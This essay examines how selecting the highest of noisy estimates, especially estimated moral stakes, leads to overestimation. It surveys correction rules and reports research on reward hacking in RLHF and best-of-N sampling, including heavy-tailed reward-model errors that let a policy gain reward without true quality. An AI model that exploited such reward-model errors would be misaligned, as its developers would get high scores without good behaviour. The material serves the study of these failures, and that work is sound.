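Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He argues that calibration defeats it instead, meaning that nobody should be able to predict from the size of an estimate whether it is too high. Bayesian updating ensures calibration only if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, an assumption called realizability. Without realizability, the agent can keep overestimating even after many of its high estimates have turned out too high.

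A learner designed for calibration would correct the pattern directly. In Demski's example, options with estimated values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, so the learner lowers all such estimates. This correction requires many past cases and gives little protection at extreme values that the learner has rarely seen.

Demski also argues that including the true hypothesis may not be enough. A hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the outcome. If the true hypothesis has less than half the total weight, the action that scores best under the mixture may score 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under all the others. Overestimating a rival's stake makes this more likely. Suppose the true hypothesis has a credence of 0.6, its rival has 0.4, and both stakes are 1. If the agent overestimates the rival's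 stake as 2, the weights become 0.6 and 0.8, and the true hypothesis loses its majority.

The worst case may be uncommon. Demski notes that plausible hypotheses usually overlap because they have to fit the same evidence about what people want. But hypotheses that agree about familiar plans may still disagree about strange ones, which a powerful search will consider.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the threshold of one half applies only if utility is roughly linear in resources. If a hypothesis assigns steep losses to running short of something vital, maximizing the sum will usually preserve a minimum of it. Armstrong also defines human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, which makes the right answer realizable by definition. Demski still preferred a theory that doesn't assume realizability, partly because people don't exactly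 have utility functions.

Demski mentions a weighted product as an alternative to the sum. The agent raises each utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so an action that scores 0 under any hypothesis scores 0 overall. This also reduces the effect of errors in the stakes. With linear utilities and a budget to divide, maximizing the product gives each hypothesis a share proportional to its weight. In the earlier example with estimates of 10, 1, 1 and 0.1, the overestimated hypothesis would get 83% of the budget under the product and all of it under the sum.

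Armstrong's fuller reply, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, defends the weighted sum against more cautious rules, mainly the rule that maximizes the minimum score across all candidate utility functions. He argues that anyone who prefers that rule should have a reason to think the sum will go wrong. They can then ask how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and include the answer in the sum.

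The minimum ignores trade-offs, and Armstrong shows the problems this causes. Suppose a trillion trillion things might be vital, but only a few are. Under the minimum, a threat to any one of them counts as a threat to something vital. If one score is already very low, an agent following the rule will also sacrifice any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of raising it.

Armstrong concedes that no mixture helps if it leaves out something that matters. He is less worried about wrong constants, which tend to do little damage in his model because its utility functions severely penalize losing anything vital. A stake is one of these constants, and in a mixture without those penalties, overestimating it can redirect the whole budget, so his reassurance doesn't apply to the cases in the earlier sections.

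One commenter described a vehicle crossing a minefield laid by an opponent who knows the possible routes. If the driver can't predict where the mines are, the game-theoretic strategy is to choose a route at random, with probabilities that do well against the worst placement. This resembles maximizing the worst-case outcome more than maximizing the average. It is a good reason for caution when someone else supplies the stakes estimates and gains from the agent's mistakes, as a Pascal's mugger does.

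### Whether ignorance can have a prior

Armstrong's argument requires the agent to quantify its reason for caution. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) doubts that this is always possible. He spent about two and a half years as an analyst at GiveWell.

He thinks the Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organization with plenty of past data on estimated and realized values. Most donors have no such data. Recommending the correction to them anyway is what the writer David Chapman calls a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a hard problem with a simple method that needs something people don't have.

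Smith illustrates the difficulty with his own guesses at the probability that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime. He starts at 1 in 10,000, moves to 1 in 100, then settles on 1 in 1,000. A decision that depends on such a figure could change with each guess. Assigning equal probabilities to the possibilities doesn't help in general, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He also questions Karnofsky's advice to adjust estimates by intuition. Anyone who can draw a prior can calculate with it, so an intuition that can't be used in a calculation probably isn't a prior.

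Smith recommends using several models, testing them where results come quickly, and learning more about the subject, rather than applying a formula. He gives insecticide-treated bed nets as an example of an option that looks good under several models. Randomized trials found fewer deaths with nets, malaria tends to decline in places that receive them, and separate evidence supports each step from killing mosquitoes to preventing infections.

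Readers debated the essay, *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter named Kyle argued that disagreement about a prior doesn't show that the correction is flawed. An agent with several plausible priors can average over them, and one that worries too much about unreliable estimates will favor safe options of low value. Kyle also asked whether the essay gave any advice that wouldn't apply equally to someone choosing projects at random. The reply was that extra models take time and money, and that it is worth spending more of both where the curse is severe.

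Smith pointed out that venture capitalists rarely make Bayesian calculations, even though a method that improved their choices would be worth a lot of money. Kyle, who had interned at a small venture capital firm, replied that they still rely on numerical estimates, but cruder ones.

Another commenter objected that Smith and Winkler's theorem offers no protection when the prior doesn't match the world. Suppose nine coins are fair and a tenth is known to land heads 60% of the time. An agent wants the coin most likely to land heads. It wrongly gives each fair coin a uniform prior, which treats every long-run frequency of heads as equally likely, and flips each coin twice. A fair coin that lands heads twice then has a posterior mean of 75%, which beats the biased coin. There is a 92% chance that this happens to at least one of the nine, so the agent chooses the best coin only 8% of the time,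 less often than if it had picked at random.

Kyle replied that the fault lies in the prior, and that the example relies on knowledge the agent lacks. That is true, but agents comparing value hypotheses usually lack such knowledge. With coins, the agent can at least discover the mistake. Two flips of the same coin would match two-thirds of the time if the uniform prior were right, but two flips of a fair coin match half the time. After enough pairs, the agent would see that its prior was too wide.

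### No feedback on exchange rates

A company that has launched many products can run a similar check by comparing its forecasts with its sales. It can learn how far sales usually fall short of its highest forecasts and lower its next high forecast accordingly. Smith had this kind of data in mind, and a calibrated learner of the kind Demski describes needs it too.

Outcomes can correct only part of an estimated stake. Suppose an agent gives high stakes to a hypothesis about insect suffering and funds a project that it expects to spare a million insects. If a later count finds 100,000, the agent learns that the empirical part of its estimate was ten times too high. But no count can show how much an insect's pain matters compared with a broken promise. If the agent gives insect pain 1,000 times too much weight in that comparison, the project can still go exactly as forecast, and the agent will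 have overvalued it without ever being disappointed by the result.

Past cases can therefore be used to calibrate only the empirical part. An exchange rate that people have set by decision is an exception, since an AI system can ask them what they decided. Further reflection and other people's opinions can show how much judgments of an exchange rate vary, but they provide more estimates rather than outcomes to check those estimates against, and the estimates may all share the same error.

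The missing feedback also makes the simpler methods below harder to tune. An advertiser can try several settings and keep the one that earns the most clicks, but there is no similar score for judging which setting best corrects an exchange rate.

### Subtracting a penalty for noise

One commenter on Smith's essay proposed penalizing charities with wide confidence intervals, but didn't know how large the penalty should be. Bax and colleagues had studied a rule of this kind in 2012 for choosing online advertisements. It picks the option with the highest

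yᵢ − cσᵢ,

where yᵢ is the estimate, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its error and c is a constant. The rule needs the noise levels and a value for c, but no prior.

The ten actions from Arbital (five worth $10 with errors of $2, five worth −$20 with errors of $100) show what the penalty can do. The last column changes the example so that the noisy actions are worth $50 and really are the best:

| Penalty c | Average value of the chosen action, noisy ones worth −$20 | Average value of the chosen action, noisy ones worth $50 |
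|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$17 | $50 |
| 1 | −$2 | $42 |
| 2 | $8 | $20 |
| 3 | $10 | $11 |

With c = 2, the penalty cuts the chance of picking a noisy action worth −$20 from 90% to 5%. If the noisy actions are worth $50, the same penalty loses $30 on average. The best c depends on whether noisy options tend to be worse or better than the others, which the agent would have known from a prior.

For multiplicative errors, the agent can subtract the penalty cσ from the base-10 logarithm of the estimate, which divides the estimate by 10 to the power of cσ. In the earlier comparison, the grounded stakes estimate was 10, with an error of half an order of magnitude, and the speculative estimate was 1,000, with an error of two orders. With c = 1, the penalized estimates are 3.2 and 10, so the speculative hypothesis ranks higher. With c = 2, they are 1 and 0.1, so the grounded hypothesis ranks higher. The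 ranking switches at c = 4/3.

The penalty always lowers noisy estimates, even when shrinkage would raise them. If the estimate for the speculative hypothesis were 0.01, a log-normal prior with a median of 1 and a spread of one order of magnitude would raise it to about 3.3. The penalty with c = 1 would lower it to 0.0001. If the agent had neglected a hypothesis by mistake, the penalty would make it even more likely to keep neglecting it.

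The guarantees for this rule are weak. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies options whose true values all come from one unknown distribution, with normal errors of known size. A small penalty improves on choosing the highest estimate when the noise levels differ, as Bax and colleagues had shown. But for any distribution in a broad class with tails no heavier than exponential, there are noise levels at which the rule does poorly for every value of c, even one chosen after seeing the estimates.

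The construction has one exact estimate, some slightly noisy ones and many very noisy ones. A small penalty leaves a very noisy option in first place. A penalty large enough to prevent this also rules out the slightly noisy options, which are the ones worth choosing from. The rule then does no better than a constant multiple of the average option, while the best policy gets a constant fraction of the expected maximum. The result shows that the penalty has no general guarantee, but one step of the proof assumes at least e⁶⁰⁶ options, or about 10²⁶³, so it doesn't show that the penalty works badly for ten hypotheses.

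### Ignoring the noisiest estimates

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues propose a different policy, which leaves out the noisiest options. The agent doesn't know how much noise is too much, because that depends on how widely the true values vary. It therefore sorts the options from least to most noisy and draws a random fraction between 0 and 1. It keeps that fraction of the options, starting with the least noisy, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The policy uses only the order of the noise levels, which may be all an agent can judge about the noise in its stakes estimates.

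The guarantee requires that a fraction f of the n options have small errors. Specifically, their standard deviations must be at most the expected maximum of fn true values, divided by 5√(2 ln n). The policy then obtains, on average, at least

f²/20

of what someone who knew every true value would get. The proof is short. With probability at least a half, none of the errors in the quiet group is large enough to matter much. The random fraction also has a fair chance of keeping a substantial part of that group and nothing noisier.

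When there are only a few value hypotheses, this guarantee is weak. If half the options are quiet (f = ½), f²/20 is 1/80. Picking one of ten options at random gives at least a tenth of the expected maximum on average, because the maximum of ten nonnegative values is never more than their sum. The policy's guarantee exceeds that of random choice only when there are more than 80 options. The policy may perform far better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show this. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also prove that if nearly all the estimates are very noisy, even an agent that knows the true distribution may do little better than chance.

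The policy assumes that the true values of noisy and quiet options are drawn from the same distribution. Suppose five grounded hypotheses have true stakes of 10 and five speculative ones have true stakes of 1,000. At least half the time, the random fraction excludes every speculative hypothesis, and the agent gives up 99% of the available stake. The theorem also assumes that errors are added to the true value, so it doesn't automatically apply to stakes with multiplicative errors.

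### Limiting the worst-case regret

The rules so far assume something about how true values are distributed. In *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022) let an adversary choose the true values. The agent knows the distribution of each estimate's error, and the errors are independent with mean zero. The agent tries to keep its regret small for the worst possible set of true values, where regret is the best option's value minus the average value of the option it picks.

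Their rule subtracts an offset from each estimate and picks the highest result. Each offset depends only on that option's own error distribution. To find it, imagine choosing between the option, with unknown value v, and an alternative worth exactly 0. If the agent takes the option when its estimate exceeds a threshold t, it can go wrong in two ways. It passes over a good option with an average loss of

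v × P(error ≤ t − v), for v > 0,

or takes a bad one with an average loss of

|v| × P(error > t − v), for v < 0.

The offset is the threshold that makes the larger of the two worst-case losses as small as possible.

If an error distribution is symmetric, the two losses balance at t = 0, so the offset is zero however wide the distribution is. When all the errors are symmetric, the rule picks the highest raw estimate. This is consistent with the case for a noise penalty, because the agent here has a different aim. An adversary can make the noisy option either the best or the worst, so the agent has no reason to favor or penalize it.

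Skewed errors require an offset, which may raise the estimate. Suppose an estimate is 1 too low nine times in ten and too high by between 1 and about 3,000 the rest of the time, but is correct on average. In a calculation based on Mahdian and colleagues' example, the rule adds 0.8 to the estimate, which cuts the worst-case regret from 0.9 to 0.18. A noise penalty would instead lower the estimate, even though it is probably too low already.

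The rule's regret is at most 24 times the lowest achievable regret when there are two options, and at most 57,000 times for any number of options. These factors are probably far too pessimistic, since the worst example Mahdian and colleagues know of has a factor of 2. A rule that sometimes chooses at random can do better still. If an error is equally likely to be 1 or −1, such a rule can keep regret to ¼, while any fixed rule risks a regret of at least ½.

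This is the only one of these rules that allows for arbitrarily unequal true values. It can still lose a lot when they differ, because even the lowest achievable regret may be large. With two options and a combined normal error of 100, choosing the higher estimate loses up to 17 on average. The loss is largest when one option is really about 75 better than the other.

The rule has further limits when applied to stakes. Log-normal errors are symmetric on the log scale, so applying the rule there changes no estimates, and speculative hypotheses keep their full advantage. Mahdian and colleagues developed the rule for settings such as physical measurement, where the noise is easier to know than the prior. Both are hard to know when a stakes estimate comes from a philosophical argument. The rule's guarantee is also limited to picking a single item. It fails for finding the shortest route through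 a network, because errors accumulate along the route. A compromise that serves several hypotheses likewise combines several errors.

### Estimating the winner again

An agent can also estimate the selected stake again and discard the original figure. Machine learning researchers do something similar when they compare models on a validation set and measure the winner on a separate test set. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* explains that the winner tends to do worse on the test set than on the validation set. If researchers try enough models, the top scorers may even do worse on the test set than models with lower validation scores.

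The second estimate needs no prior. If its error is independent of the errors in the original estimates, that error did not affect the selection, so the second estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. With ten equal stakes and errors of one order of magnitude, the winner's original estimate is typically 32 times too high, while the median of the second estimate equals the true stake. Averaging the logarithms of the two estimates would still leave a result about six times too high.

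A second estimate is less likely than a noise penalty to rule out a truly high stake, because it will usually confirm that the stake is high, but it can still miss one. Suppose a stake is really 100 times its rival's, the rival's stake is known exactly, and the new estimate has an error of two orders of magnitude. The new estimate will fall below the rival's stake 16% of the time. An agent that then moves to the runner-up should re-estimate that stake too, because the original estimate of it was also high.

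An independent second estimate is hard to get, because someone who re-estimates the stakes of total utilitarianism will probably read the same arguments as before. If the log errors of the two estimates have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, and the first estimate is 32 times too high, the second will typically be about 6 times too high. New data on the number of beings affected can provide an independent estimate of the empirical part of the stakes, but not of the exchange rate.

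### Capping the stakes

A cap replaces every stakes estimate above some maximum with that maximum. To set one, the agent must be able to name a level that no true stake exceeds, or beyond which it would rather not follow its estimates. No hypothesis can then have a weight above its credence times the cap. With a cap of 50, the firefighting robot's deontological hypothesis has a weight of at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. This is less than the utilitarian hypothesis's 0.99, so the robot follows the utilitarian hypothesis.

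If the stake really is 9,000, the right weight is 90, and the cap makes the robot give up about 89 units of expected value. The agent also treats all estimates above the cap alike, so it chooses between a hypothesis with an estimated stake of 1,000 and one with an estimated stake of a million by credence alone.

A cap doesn't stop the choice from favoring overestimates below it. With ten hypotheses whose true stakes are all 1 and errors of one order of magnitude, a cap of 100 affects the winner's estimate only about 21% of the time, and the estimate is usually far too high even when the cap doesn't affect it. A lower cap limits more of these errors but erases more of the real differences in stakes. At the extreme, normalization, voting and bargaining procedures such as the one Kaczmarek and colleagues propose discard the stakes estimates, which removes their errors but also their information.

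The cap also needs a unit, because 100 times the stake of hypothesis 1 is a different limit from 100 times the stake of hypothesis 2. An agent that doesn't know the exchange rate between the two hypotheses can't convert one limit into the other.

### Buying information before acting

Sometimes the agent can reduce the noise before it chooses. Suppose it has equal credence in two hypotheses that recommend opposite actions. The first has a known stake of 1, and the second has a stake equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. If the agent acts now, it should follow the second hypothesis, for an expected value of 0.5 × 5.05 = 2.525. If it first learns the stake, it can follow the second hypothesis when the stake is 10 (worth 5) and the first when it is 0.1 (worth 0.5). This averages 2.75, so the information is worth 0.225.

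All of that value comes from the chance that the agent will change its mind. Now suppose the agent has overestimated the second stake and is certain it is between 2 and 1,000. No result it expects could change its choice, so it assigns the information no value, even if the true stake is 0.1. An agent therefore sees the least reason to check an estimate when it is most overconfident about it. A fixed rule to re-examine whichever hypothesis leads would protect against this, though some of the studies would be unnecessary.

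Studying takes time as well as money. If a hypothesis with very high true stakes concerns harm that is happening now, the harm done during the delay may outweigh the value of the information. The agent needs some idea of the stakes to compare the two, so gathering information doesn't remove the need for a prior.

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, one reader argued that gathering information could solve much of the problem for AI systems. A system with many plausible utility functions would put a high value on asking its overseers questions, especially about any plan that scores very low under one of those functions. It would keep asking until the same next action was best under all the remaining functions, or until no question could distinguish between them.

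Demski was concerned with what happens after that. The system can't spend unlimited resources learning ever finer details of human preferences, and some hypotheses may fit all the evidence it can gather. It will then optimize whatever mixture of hypotheses remains, and may choose actions that are bad under one plausible hypothesis because they are good under the others. The reader suggested that the system should meanwhile choose actions compatible with a wide range of values, because people may learn more about their own values as they reflect.

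With value hypotheses, an agent can reach this point quickly. Once it has counted the beings affected and measured what can be measured, only the exchange rates remain uncertain. If those rates are moral facts, further reflection might bring the agent closer to them, and it could be worth giving up a lot to keep its options open. If no fact settles them, waiting won't make the estimates more accurate, although people may use the time to agree on a convention.

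## Evidence from learned reward models

Developers of language models already combine noisy estimates of what people want. A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or another model, picks the better of two responses. They then either train a language model to produce high-scoring responses (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or have it write N responses and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). Both methods can lead to reward hacking, in which responses score well without being good.

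### Adding the scores of two models

Most reward models assume that people prefer response i to response j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores. A gap in scores therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one response, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 99% of people prefer correct punctuation, the gap is 4.6. If 60% prefer the kinder of two answers, the gap is 0.4. Adding a punctuation score to a kindness score would give punctuation about eleven times the influence.

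Some developers combine several reward models of the same objective into an ensemble, so disagreement among the models is a sign of error. Others add up scores from models of separate objectives, such as accuracy and readability. A mixture of value hypotheses is more like the second kind of system, in which a model whose scores vary more has more influence on the total.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, simulate two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. Its correlation with each reward is that reward's standard deviation divided by 5.1, which gives 0.20 for the first and 0.98 for the second. If the scores are normally distributed and a developer keeps the response with the highest sum out of 100, the winner compares with the average response as follows:

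| Spread of model B (model A's is 1) | Winner's lead on A, in A's standard deviations | Winner's lead on B, in B's standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

If one standard deviation on either model is really worth the same, a spread of 5 makes the developer lose 17% of the achievable gain. This problem can't arise with a single reward model, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

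### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

RLHF usually includes a penalty for departing from the original language model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x and P(x) is the new model's. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will avoid outputs on which the reward model is badly wrong.

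Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some new model has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof makes outputs with rewards above a threshold t slightly more common. Suppose the original chance of a reward above x is x⁻³. Raising the average reward by 15 then costs less and less as the threshold rises:

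| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

If the chance of a reward above x were e⁻ˣ, the same increase would require a KL divergence of about 15 at any high threshold. When the extreme rewards come from errors and true value is light-tailed, the average true value hardly changes, because almost all outputs stay the same. Unlike Thomas and Kwa's selection theorem, this result doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value.

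Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value do not cause this harm. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the policy favors high V exactly as it would without errors.

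The harmful policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training process, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the highest values to estimate how slowly a distribution's tail falls.

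Pythia's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with very high Starling scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.026 in reward, so these sequences did not offer a way to raise average reward with little KL divergence.

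These tests measured scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't show whether the errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, because in earlier experiments optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered true quality.

Later work by Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), *Whether or Where?*, directly examines how scores relate to quality. It assumes that true reward has a maximum and that errors in the score are independent of true reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme selection then gains nothing, as in Thomas and Kwa's theorem. If they are normal, the true reward of the best-of-N answer approaches the maximum as N grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, true reward levels off between its starting average and the maximum. For example, if half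 of all answers are correct, correct answers are worth 1 and the rest 0, and the Laplace errors have a scale of 1, accuracy levels off at 73%.

Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than a random choice if their spread is largest for bad responses. A normal density falls as exp(−(s − r)²/2σ²), so at a very high score s, a larger standard deviation σ matters more than a higher true reward r. Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift". In one simulation where best-of-N failed this way, the scores still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. When an agent ranks value hypotheses by raw weight, larger errors give speculative hypotheses the same advantage over well-understood ones.

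Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 pairings of model and task set, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With a 7B Starling model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. Choosing among fewer responses, with the limit set using separate data, improved accuracy in the six exceptions by an average of 9.2 points over choosing among all 32.

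The spread of the highest scores was no better than chance at predicting where such a limit would help. Accuracy among the top-scoring responses and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted it very well. This weakens the case for judging a reward model by the tail of its scores alone. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches the compatible theoretical conclusion that best-of-N can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the tail.

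A sample of 32 responses can't rule out problems among the very top responses. If a reward model fails only on the top 0.1% of responses, the failure can change best-of-32 accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, but best-of-1,000 accuracy by up to 63.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) tested values of N up to 1,024 in *Best-of-Tails*, using three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy typically rose at first and then fell as N grew. They also estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, and the tails ranged from light to heavy. But their scores have a maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum, so their estimates can't be compared with those of Kwa and colleagues. Their method chooses more cautiously when the tail is heavy in this sense, and it outperformed fixed rules.

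### A proxy that is a posterior mean

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a policy can gain from a limited amount of preference data. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which responses will be admissible. The policy's KL divergence from an original policy that ignores rewards can be at most K.

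Whatever proxy the policy uses, its average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term limits how far the policy can move, and the M term limits how much information it can use. If p is 0.01, then M = 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and ten times as many allow at most 4.7σ. Raising K above log(1 + 2pM) doesn't raise the limit on the gain.

For the matching lower bound, Aouad and colleagues use the posterior mean as the proxy, so a response's score is its average true reward given the comparison data T. The policy sees only T and the admissible responses, and admissibility carries no information about rewards. For any such policy, then,

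E[true reward of the chosen response] = E[proxy score of the chosen response].

This is the guarantee that Smith and Winkler's correction gives, now for a policy with a KL limit. The policy that maximizes the proxy also maximizes expected true reward, and relaxing the limit can't make it worse. When p√(2M) is at least 4, some choice of comparisons and original policy yields a gain of at least

cσ √min{K, log(p√(2M))},

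where c is a positive constant. If the comparisons are noisy, c also depends on the amount of noise.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with M. They used a 70B reward model to supply the "true" rewards and trained proxies with 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any N up to 8,192. The peaks closely followed √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well. These proxies came from ordinary reward-model training and were not posterior means, so the experiment doesn't test the guarantee.

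The proof also assumes a correct prior and a single objective. An agent with several objectives would need the posterior mean of the whole weighted sum, including the stakes, but comparisons under one objective contain no information about how much another matters.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Ensembles are the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three rules for combining their scores: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula,

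r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average is over the possible rewards r. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. In between, r̃ is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose three models give one response scores of 1, 4 and 7, and all give another response a 3:

| β | r̃ for the disputed response | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 4 | 4 |
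| 10 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| Near 0 | 1 | Falls without limit |

The disputed response wins at β = 3 and loses at β = 1. The formula makes the level of caution explicit, but the developer still has to choose β.

Uncertainty penalties have had some success in experiments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards when the reward model is unsure or its human labels are inconsistent. The method cut reward hacking by 93.6% in GridWorld, a set of simple simulated environments, and was also tested on simulated robots. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes atypical responses in best-of-N on mathematics and reasoning questions. The penalty works if it is small for ordinary responses and large for unusual ones, where the reward model is least reliable.

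Both methods target outputs that a reward model scores inaccurately. An inflated stake increases an objective's influence on every output, including typical ones. An ensemble would reveal the inflation only if its members disagreed about the scale. If ten models of animal welfare all use the same mistaken exchange rate, their estimates can agree perfectly and all be a hundred times too high.

### Normalizing each objective

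Experiments with several objectives are closer to the problem of stakes. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has a language model write a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Developers with several rewards usually add them before this step, so the reward with the largest spread dominates. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds that a reward with a large scale can also dominate the standard deviation.

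Ichihara and colleagues normalize each reward separately before adding them together. They first compared this method with GRPO on a choice among 50 actions with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, while the new method learned all three. The first and third rewards had the same true average for every action. The test therefore shows that noise in one reward can prevent or slow the learning of another, but it did not involve an objective whose importance had been exaggerated.

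In their translation experiments, one reward measured accuracy and the other readability. GRPO training led Llama, a 3B model, to answer in English when asked for Japanese, because the readability measure gave English text a high score. A separate language model judged the results against those of the untrained model. The Chinese experiment also included a repaired readability measure that penalized text in the wrong language:

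| Llama, English to Chinese | Wins against untrained model, original measure | Wins, repaired measure |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Separate normalization | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Repairing the measure nearly eliminated the gap. Most of the damage therefore required both a faulty measure and a large spread, so the result can't show how much damage a wrong scale would do by itself. When the two rewards were a general quality score and a target length, which pull in opposite directions, separate normalization left Llama and Qwen almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome, but it is right only if the two objectives matter equally.

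Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend a similar method for a different reason. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO converts them to −0.71 and 0.71, and it converts 0 and 2 to the same values. Normalizing each reward separately preserves more of these distinctions. Compared with GRPO, it raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another. This is evidence that separate normalization improves the training signal, but it isn't evidence about errors in scale.

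*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) points out that normalizing each reward component separately erases differences in scale that may be intentional. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that normalizing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when responses are nearly equally good, and that omitting this step improved quality with a learned reward model.

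Normalization also can't correct an error in a weight applied afterward. Liu and colleagues normalize each reward and then multiply it by a weight for its priority. Stakes estimates also enter the mixture as weights after normalization, so normalizing the rewards doesn't reduce a tenfold overestimate of the stakes.

Two experiments deliberately changed the balance between rewards. *ToolRL* (2025) began one training run with the reward for correctness at a third of its normal scale, then restored it and halved the reward for correct formatting. This changed the ratio between the two rewards sixfold, but it was a training schedule, not a mistake about their importance. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) slightly altered one of several reward models and found large changes in performance across tasks. This shows how sensitive a combined system can be, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale because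 the experiment altered the reward model itself.

### A direct test

None of these experiments assigns known stakes to several objectives, adds random errors to the estimated stakes and measures how much value is lost as a result. Such a test would take few resources. An experimenter could collect 1,000 responses to each of several hundred prompts and score them on eight objectives that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, how long an answer is and whether it follows a required format. Because these scores would be exact, any error would come from the estimated stakes.

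The experimenter would rescale each objective, give them equal credence and draw their true stakes from a known prior. The selector would receive only estimates of these stakes, with the log-symmetric errors used earlier and σ set to 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. It would choose the response with the highest weighted sum. The experimenter would then calculate that response's value at the true stakes and compare it with the selector's prediction and the value of the best available response. The experimenter would reuse the same responses for thousands of draws of the stakes and errors.

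If scores are uncorrelated and normally distributed with equal spread, the selector is expected to get a fraction of the possible gain equal to the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, as with the square-root utilities earlier. This fraction doesn't depend on N, whereas the failures that Gui and colleagues studied depend heavily on it. Varying N and the number of objectives separately would therefore help distinguish errors in scale from ordinary reward hacking. Real scores are correlated and not exactly normal, so the fraction might differ.

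The test should compare raw estimates against equal weights, a cap, a noise penalty and shrinkage, using both the correct prior and a wrong one. In half of the runs, some estimates should be much noisier than others, because a correction is most likely to change the ranking in those cases. As a check, multiplying every estimate by the same factor should change nothing.

A smaller number of runs should train a language model on the weighted sum. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on the easiest objective regardless of the weights. An overestimated stake might therefore matter less in training than in best-of-N sampling if its objective is hard, and more if its objective is easy.

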